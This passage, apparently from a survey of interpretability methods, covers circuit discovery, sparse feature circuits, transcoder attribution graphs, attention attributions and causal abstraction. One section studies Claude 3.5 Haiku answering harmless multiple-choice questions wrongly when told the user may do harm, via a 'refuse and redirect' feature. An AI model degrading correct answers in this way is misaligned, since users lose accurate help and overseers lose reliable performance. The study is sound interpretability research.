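The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Early results for learned features in Gemma-2-2B were similar to those for neurons.

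Most of these experiments used zero ablation, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Addition was a partial exception to the lack of specificity. Removing only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. The circuit can therefore contain task-specific parts, but testing whether the whole circuit is necessary doesn't separate them from the shared parts.

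Both methods rely on attribution, so the exact figures apply only to attribution circuits. But the underlying problem affects any finder that treats a whole MLP as one node. Such a finder will include MLPs that many tasks need, because ablating them hurts performance. Edge circuits can be more selective because they can include an MLP's output to one head without including its output to other components.

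### Prompt sets that mix mechanisms

Circuit finders usually average their scores over a set of prompts, which assumes the model handles all of them the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to find one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the whole set, keeping the top 5% of edges.

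| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was largely a combination of the two: 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's high faithfulness might conclude that it was a single mechanism.

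Even within a single task, a circuit that is faithful on one version may not be faithful on another. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of four tasks, for instance with active or passive sentences, and found a circuit for each version. Both circuits remained faithful on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. A Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

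These failures are better evidence of different mechanisms than low edge overlap, because the circuits don't work on each other's prompts. But a one-way failure can also mean that one version needs only some of the parts the other does. Small circuits may also leave out parts that both versions use. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the clearest cases, and all come from IOI or entity binding.

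Rai and colleagues obtained similar results for mixed prompt sets with real edge patching and with EAP, so the problem affects any finder that builds one circuit from an average over prompts. Attribution can also help researchers look for the different mechanisms, because it can quickly score every edge on every prompt. Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar scores and find a separate circuit for each group.

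They treat these groups as hypotheses, which they test by checking whether each circuit is faithful to its own group and not to others. Nanda takes a similar view of attribution patching scores. If a circuit is only a hypothesis, having several candidates is acceptable, as long as further experiments can distinguish them. One such experiment is Wang and colleagues' copying test on the Name Mover Heads, which examines what a head does instead of whether the circuit gets the answer right. Even this approach has limits, since several algorithms passed the intervention tests in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

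### Ranking parts without corrupted prompts

The choice of corrupted prompts also affects which parts of the model a circuit contains, as much for ACDC, exact patching and the usual form of Edge Pruning as for EAP. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks the parts of a model without corrupted prompts. SCA compares differently worded prompts that ask for the same thing, on the theory that their gradients all reflect the task and differ only because of the wording.

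SCA uses gradients for the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients for its activations. Its units in GPT-2 small are the 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices of each of the 12 MLPs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write 100 prompts for a task and five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task loss for every paraphrase and average the five, which reduces the effect of wording.
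2. Divide the gradients into blocks, with one block for the heads and one for the MLP in each layer. For each block, put the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which the gradients in a matrix lie. Keep the leading directions that together account for 95% of the matrix's total squared size.
4. Score each unit by multiplying two numbers:

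score of u = coherence of u's block × (u's share of the leading directions / number of weights in u)

Coherence measures how closely the gradients of different prompts agree in direction. It is the length of the average gradient after each gradient is scaled to length 1. Two gradients that point the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0.

The other factor distributes the block's score among its units. Suppose a block has two heads of equal size and one leading direction. If 80% of that direction's squared length lies in the first head's weights and 20% in the second's, the first head scores four times as high. Dividing by the number of weights keeps large units from ranking high only because of their size.

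Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, including IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and capital-city recall. They ranked the attention heads, patched the highest-ranked ones with corrupted activations, and measured how quickly performance fell. Overall, SCA did about as well as or better than EAP and EAP-IG. On four of the six GPT-2 tasks they present in most detail, it did better than all the EAP variants when they patched up to ten heads. On IOI, SCA's top ten heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as did EAP-IG's.

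The decomposition appears to matter, because ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than a random order, and ranking them by the gradients' agreement in direction often did no better or worse.

SCA still depends partly on contrasts, because its loss compares a right answer with a wrong one and its evaluation uses corrupted prompts. The evaluation damages the chosen heads and leaves the rest of the model running, so it tests location but not whether those heads are sufficient. SCA also doesn't score edges, so its output is a list of parts rather than a complete circuit. A weight's gradient measures how changing that weight would affect the loss, which differs from the indirect effect of replacing an activation.

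Zhang and colleagues also used SCA to compare tasks, by checking whether a unit's leading directions were similar across tasks. Nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small were important for all twelve tasks. The more specialised heads were mostly in layer 7 and later. SCA labelled seven heads as specific to IOI, and six were in Wang and colleagues' circuit: three S-Inhibition Heads, two Name Mover Heads and a Backup Name Mover Head.

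## Attribution between learned features

### The trouble with heads and neurons

Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs were hardly specific to any task. One likely reason is that such large parts do many unrelated jobs. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts.

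Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input. The vector b is constant, and the error is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training keeps the error small but penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. Many of the features correspond to concepts that people can recognise.

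Using SAE features as units greatly enlarges the search. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE has 64 features for each of the activation's 512 dimensions, or 32,768 in total. The 18 SAEs together have about 590,000 features, while the model has 48 attention heads and six MLPs. Attribution makes the search feasible. Few features are active on any one token, but patching every active feature at every position, and then every connection between them, would still take far too many runs.

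### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat every feature and every SAE error as a node in the model's graph. They score each node with attribution patching, using integrated gradients in their experiments. They keep the nodes that score above a threshold, then score the edges between them in a similar way.

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours features, because feature circuits could include error nodes, each of which stands for a whole vector. Performance dropped severely without the error nodes in the residual stream. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early features respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

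To get a circuit small enough to read, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" and not "do". One pathway detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs in general. Another uses features that detect the clause's boundary to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted are smaller than the ones that scored well. This one has a faithfulness of only 0.21.

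In their other test, a practical one, they trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They used attribution to find a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions, examined each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. They call this method SHIFT. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column.

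| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier came close to the one trained on balanced data, although nobody used balanced labels to edit it. Editing neurons the same way wasn't possible, because almost none of them were interpretable. The scores didn't have to be very accurate for this experiment, because they only had to put the gender features on a list short enough for a person to read.

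### From SAEs to transcoders

SAE features describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP computed it. An MLP connects earlier features to later ones through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuit analysis with SAE features therefore tends to produce circuits too large to study.

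Some attribution methods replace an MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using a large set of sparsely active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. With the MLP replaced, a signal between two features no longer has to pass through neurons.

### How to build an attribution graph

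In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined transcoders with attribution to explain single predictions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method and test it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The result is an attribution graph, which they build as follows:

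1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The attention heads stay in place.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. At every layer and position, add an error node equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. All activations and logits now match the original's.
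3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.
4. Compute the edges. The nodes are token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. One backward pass from a node gives the values of all the edges that enter it.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". This is manual work, since no automatic method proved good enough.
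7. Test the resulting hypothesis by changing features in the original model and checking the effects.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, and all three promote the same later features, so they form one supernode. Paths in the graph run from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying the word's first letter, to the output "DAG". The researchers then set each supernode's features to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for saying its first letter.

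The procedure needs no corrupted prompt, so a graph covers whatever leads to the output, including features that only mark the prompt as arithmetic. Patching between two sums would leave those features out. Researchers outside Anthropic can build such graphs with an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Memory can be a constraint, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features on a prompt.

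### One edge in numbers

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight combines the decoder vector of s, the frozen path through the model, and the encoder vector of t. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. Feature s is active at an earlier token with an activation of 4, and its decoder vector is (1, 2). An attention head carries this vector to the target's position without changing its direction, and its frozen attention weight is 0.5. The encoder vector of t is (3, −1). Ignoring normalisation,

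weight = 0.5 × (1 × 3 + 2 × (−1)) = 0.5

edge = 4 × 0.5 = 2

Suppose t has three other incoming edges: 1.5 from another feature, 1 from a token embedding and −0.5 from an error node. The four edges sum to 4, which is t's pre-activation (its value before the transcoder's activation function). If s is set to 0 and the other three sources stay the same, the pre-activation falls to exactly 2.

Attribution patching uses the same kind of product, but its gradient is only the slope at one point. Here, the computation between two features consists only of addition and multiplication by constants, so the slope is the same everywhere. For a single edge, then, the third premise of the argument for attribution is true by construction: gradients estimate effects well enough.

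It doesn't hold automatically for longer paths, because the features are nonlinear. The transcoder's activation function, JumpReLU, passes on the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. If t has a threshold of 3 and removing s lowers t's pre-activation from 4 to 2, t switches off. Its activation then falls by 4, not 2, and everything that depends on t changes accordingly.

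Pruning uses a rougher measure than the edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the absolute values sum to 5, so s supplies 0.4 of the input to t. If t supplies half of the input to the output logit, the path from s through t has an influence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With A as the matrix of these shares, the influence over paths of every length is

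B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. As with GradDrop, taking absolute values prevents opposing paths from cancelling but hides whether a node helps or hurts.

### How well the replacement stands in for the model

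Exact edges describe the frozen replacement model. Whether they also describe the original model depends on how closely the two models agree. Agreement on the chosen prompt is not evidence that they do, because the error nodes guarantee it.

Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model without error nodes, replacing all its MLPs with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. They had excluded easy prompts by choosing ones that the original completes correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still gives about 50% for full replacement. Agreement can be much higher on narrow prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from its own task.

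The transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. These errors can hide a mechanism completely. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

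Two scores measure how much a graph relies on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, so it gives partial credit to paths that include errors. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78.

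Both scores come from the graph alone. Interventions in the original model are a better test, and Ameisen and colleagues report three kinds of result:

- They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph.
- They made the same change in the frozen replacement and in the original, and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.
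- In the case studies, changing a supernode usually moved other supernodes and the output in the expected direction.

The first result is weaker than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, an intervention almost always confirms a direct edge, because it adds the source's decoder vectors to the residual stream and the target's encoder reads them through the same fixed weights. The real test is whether the effect reaches a third feature and the output. A correlation that includes directly connected pairs mixes results from that test with nearly guaranteed confirmations.

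The researchers also had some freedom in the case studies. They usually changed several features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to 0 had too little effect. One reason may be that the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism.

Even so, the interventions could have failed, and some succeeded in detail. For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in "36" disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

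*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats interventions as a stronger test than matching outputs. An intervention is a partly independent test, because the features belong to the transcoder but the effect appears in the original model. The test is more informative when it includes a comparison with features chosen another way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for image generators, compared features chosen from the graph with features chosen only because they were active together. In one model, intervening on the graph's features corrected a colour bias more often and destroyed the pictured object less often, though it still destroyed a third of the objects.

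### Shortcuts in the replacement

A transcoder could match every MLP output and still compute it differently. Olah (2025) compares this to different sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different steps, and demonstrates the problem in a toy model. He discusses Jacobian matching as one possible remedy. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so a transcoder that matched the MLP's Jacobian would respond to small changes in the input as the MLP does.

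Cross-layer transcoders carry an extra risk of hiding intermediate steps. Suppose a model detects a city in layer 1, uses it to identify the country in layer 2, and uses the country to find the currency in layer 3. A cross-layer feature for the city can write the country into the output of layer 2 and the currency into the output of layer 3. Training rewards this because the outputs are right and fewer features are active, but the graph shows the city leading straight to the currency. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in 2026, found this problem in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits and still matched the model's behaviour.

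Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case of this in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs from per-layer transcoders contain a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merges into features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show. The average path has 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Shorter paths make cross-layer graphs easier to read but can also make them wrong.

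The choice between the two designs may matter less than it first appeared. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Its own cross-layer design scored highest, but with 360 active features per token it beat the per-layer version by only 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on the completeness score. Another cross-layer design, with fewer active features, scored no higher than the per-layer one on replacement and lowest of the four on completeness. Neither score can detect the shortcuts in the toy model, because a graph with no error nodes can still skip steps.

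*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, which also raises doubts about how much transcoders add. In the early layers of attribution graphs, however, such copies make up at most a third of the features.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it leaves out why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name. It doesn't show how the model selected that word, which is the interesting part. The researchers call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

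Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score for two positions is a product of the residual stream at the query position and the residual stream at the key position, with a fixed matrix between them. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the product expands into one term for each pair:

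score = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (weight of the pair in this head)

Suppose the query position has a feature for "an answer is needed" with strength 2, and the key position has features for "correct answer" with strength 3 and "year" with strength 1. If the head's weights for the two query-key pairs are 0.5 and −1, the terms are 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, which add up to an attention score of 1. A complete expansion also has terms for the bias and the SAE error at each position.

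The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses one attention layer, and its attention part is a simple sum over that layer's heads. However, signals pass through the real MLPs again, so those attributions are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

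In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name respond both to the word at the key position being a name and to it being the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

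The model answers multiple-choice questions in a similar way. Certain heads attend to the right option when features for "correct answer" at the key position interact with features for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" at the query position. Moving the "correct answer" features to another option changed the model's answer. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model computes these features, because error nodes obscured the inputs the features receive from other tokens.

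The method explains a score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing positions. A researcher still has to work out by hand why a head did not attend elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead compares covariances to divide the shared space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components.

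### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues used these attention attributions to explain an unwanted behaviour. They gave 129 two-option multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%. They wanted to know whether the model could no longer identify the right answer, or identified it but did not give it.

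The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model mostly still represented which option was right. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to that option. This ruled out the explanation that the heads select the right answer and a later layer reverses it.

To find what interfered, the researchers examined the feature pairs behind these heads' attention scores. The pair of "correct answer" and "answer needed" still raised the score. Features for harmful content at the key position and refusal features at the query position lowered it. One refusal feature stood out because its negative interactions were strong whenever the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers named it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

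Negatively steering the single candidate feature found by attribution raised accuracy to 93%. Steering it only in the query computation of some middle-layer heads had the same result. This is stronger evidence because it means the feature is unlikely to act mainly through another route.

In one answer-selection head, the feature's interaction with the harm feature was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. Its interaction with "correct answer" was negligible, so it doesn't suppress that feature directly. Instead, the head attends less to the correct option if the harm feature is active on it.

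If that account is right, suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should also restore the right answer, but suppression didn't do so consistently. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm together. The error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers don't yet understand.

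With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. This fits the finding that the two options came to receive similar attention, and gives little support to the idea that the model deliberately chooses wrong answers. Before post-training, the model got every question right despite the harmful sentence, but the study doesn't show whether post-training created the mechanism or only brought an existing one into use. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

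### Training attention to be sparse

Attention attributions can be hard to read because dozens of heads may carry a single edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) address this by changing the model rather than the attribution method. They continue training an existing model so that its heads pass information between as few pairs of tokens as possible.

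In their version, every link between two tokens in a head has a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The better the query matches the key, the more likely the gate is to open. The gate multiplies the usual attention weight, so a closed gate blocks the link. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model's prediction loss stays below a set target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

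The method left 0.22% of the links active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, so most heads do nothing at most tokens. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks. The GPT-2 experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens.

Draye and colleagues then ranked the parts by real patching and kept enough of them to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. In attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders, the sparse models needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of keys and queries and 3.4 times fewer heads.

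Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. The extra training may instead have replaced some mechanisms with simpler ones. In their toy example, two small models add two-digit numbers, and the one trained with the sparsity penalty uses a visibly different attention pattern. A circuit found in a sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers would have to test it by intervening on the original model, as they do with a transcoder's features.

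## Methods that look for mechanisms without ranking parts by attribution

### Causal abstraction

Circuit finders rank a model's parts, and researchers then work out what the highest-ranked ones do. In causal abstraction, researchers first write down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour, then look for the places in the model that hold the algorithm's variables. If they are right, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the model should always lead to the same answer.

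The second track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding such variables. One of its hypotheses is that models add two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do. The algorithm has a variable for each of the four digits and one for the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features of the residual stream hold the carry. An interchange intervention tests this with two sums:

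1. Choose "17+25=" and "30+47=". The carry is 1 in the first sum (7 + 5 = 12) and 0 in the second (0 + 7 = 7).
2. In the algorithm, compute 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the model on "30+47=" and store the values of the candidate features.
4. Run the model on "17+25=", but overwrite those features with the stored values.
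5. Check whether the model answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary activation patching, but the test is stricter because the model must give one particular wrong answer. If the patched features carried everything about the second sum, the model would answer 77, which would count as a failure even though the effect is large.

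### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not sit in a single head or neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a set of directions in a hidden vector. Let h be the vector on the first prompt, h′ the vector on the second, and R a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces h with

h + RᵀR(h′ − h)

This copies the part of h′ that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, if h = (1, 1), h′ = (6, 1) and the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the two vectors differ by (5, 0). The component of this difference along the direction is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the new vector is (1, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 3.4). DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

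Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that choose among ready-made features by learning a mask over them. These features were the standard dimensions of the hidden vector, its principal components, or features from public SAEs. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
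|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Mask over standard dimensions | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Mask over principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
| Mask over SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
| Whole vector | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

DAS has an advantage because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to build its features. The comparison between SAE features and standard dimensions is fairer, because both used the same mask learning. SAE features were slightly better for the continent, clearly worse for the position of the right option, and not consistently better over the whole track. This weakens the case for methods that treat learned features as the model's natural units, although other SAEs might do better.

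The failure on the carry is hard to interpret. Gemma-2's results are at chance, and Llama-3.1's are only a little better, probably because Llama-3.1 reads a multi-digit number as one token. These models may not use a carry, since a model can add without one by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Or the carry may exist in a non-linear form that DAS can't find. DAS only tests a proposed algorithm, so it doesn't provide a better one when the test fails.

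Even a high score may not identify a single explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interventions usually leave a class of explanations that all predict the same results. Which explanations remain depends on what the prompts vary. If topic and sentiment always change together, no experiment on those prompts can show that a model represents them separately. MIB's multiple-choice pairs avoid this problem by changing both the position of the right option and the labels. For example, the right answer might be D in a question with options A to D, and R in a question with options Q to T. When features are transferred from the second question to the first, the model should answer B, the second label, if the features encode the position, and R if they encode the letter itself.

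DAS uses gradients to fit directions rather than to rank parts, but the researcher still has to choose where in the model to look. For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer at a few hand-picked token positions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they searched only the four S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, so their choice of heads depended on an earlier ranking by causal effect. Among those heads, the repeated name's position matched heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 best, and its identity matched head 8.10. Directions found by DAS fitted both variables better than whole heads did, with mean squared errors of 1.93 against 2.26 for position and 2.19 against 2.67 for identity.

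### Splitting the weights into parts

SAEs and transcoders find features in a model's activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components, without assuming that heads or neurons are the right units. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. In APD, the components should add up to the original weights, few of them should be active on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

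For example, the weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is the sum of one component with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). On the input (4, 0), the first component outputs (4, 4) and the second outputs (0, 0), so the network does not need the second component on this input.

To train the components, APD has to know which of them the network is using on each input. Trying every combination is as hopeless as trying every possible circuit, so Braun and colleagues used gradients. For one output and one component P, the estimate is

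sum over all weights of (entry of P) × (gradient of the output with respect to that weight)

APD applies attribution patching to weights. It scores each component by estimating how much the output would fall if that component were subtracted from the network. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts the components so that the output stays the same.

The estimate can go wrong in the same ways as it does for activations, but the consequences can be worse here. If a flat region makes an important component look unimportant, training then shapes the components around the wrong selection. Someone also has to choose how many components to keep.

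Bushnaq and colleagues dropped the attributions later in 2025 in stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Its parts are rank-one, so each reads one direction of a layer's input and writes one direction of its output. A small trained function predicts each part's causal importance on the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, each part is multiplied by a random number between g and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can be almost entirely removed. Training penalizes changes in the output under these random ablations, and it also penalizes high importances.

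Random ablation helps with redundancy because it removes many parts at once. If two parts in SPD were redundant in the same way as the two heads with m = min(1, h₁ + h₂), noising them one at a time would give both a score of 0. But if both had an importance of 0 in SPD, scaling them by random draws of 0.2 and 0.3 would reduce m from 1 to 0.5. Training must therefore give them some importance, for instance 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

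SPD still assigns every part a number that represents the effect of removing it. It replaces the gradient estimate with a learned prediction, and single ablations with joint ones. Turner and colleagues describe it as more scalable and robust than APD, but the only follow-up work they mention is on small transformers, including GPT-2.

### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to analyze. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. This limits which units can affect each other, so each unit has few inputs to explain. Draye and colleagues' sparse attention instead limits which tokens exchange information.

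Circuits still have to be extracted from a sparse model, though the search is easier because there are fewer connections. The researchers used simple tasks in which the model must choose between two completions, and trained masks to find a small set of parts that can do each task. This method doesn't rank parts by attribution, but as in Edge Pruning, the gradient that updates each mask has the same form as an attribution patching score.

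According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, models with sparser weights are easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models improve the trade-off. A sparse model is also a different model from the one people want to understand. The OpenAI researchers tried to address this by coupling a sparse model's representations to those of an ordinary dense model, so that the sparse model could serve as an interpretable stand-in. As with transcoders, the stand-in may not compute its answers in the same way as the dense model.

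A small circuit can be a misleading description even of the sparse model it comes from. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found circuits that were small and readable but unfaithful to the model's computation. Drori warns against judging these models only by how small a circuit can be at a given loss.

### Reading the weights directly

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Virtual weights, which describe the direct connections between components, are the same for every prompt, so a researcher who could interpret them would have a description of the whole model.

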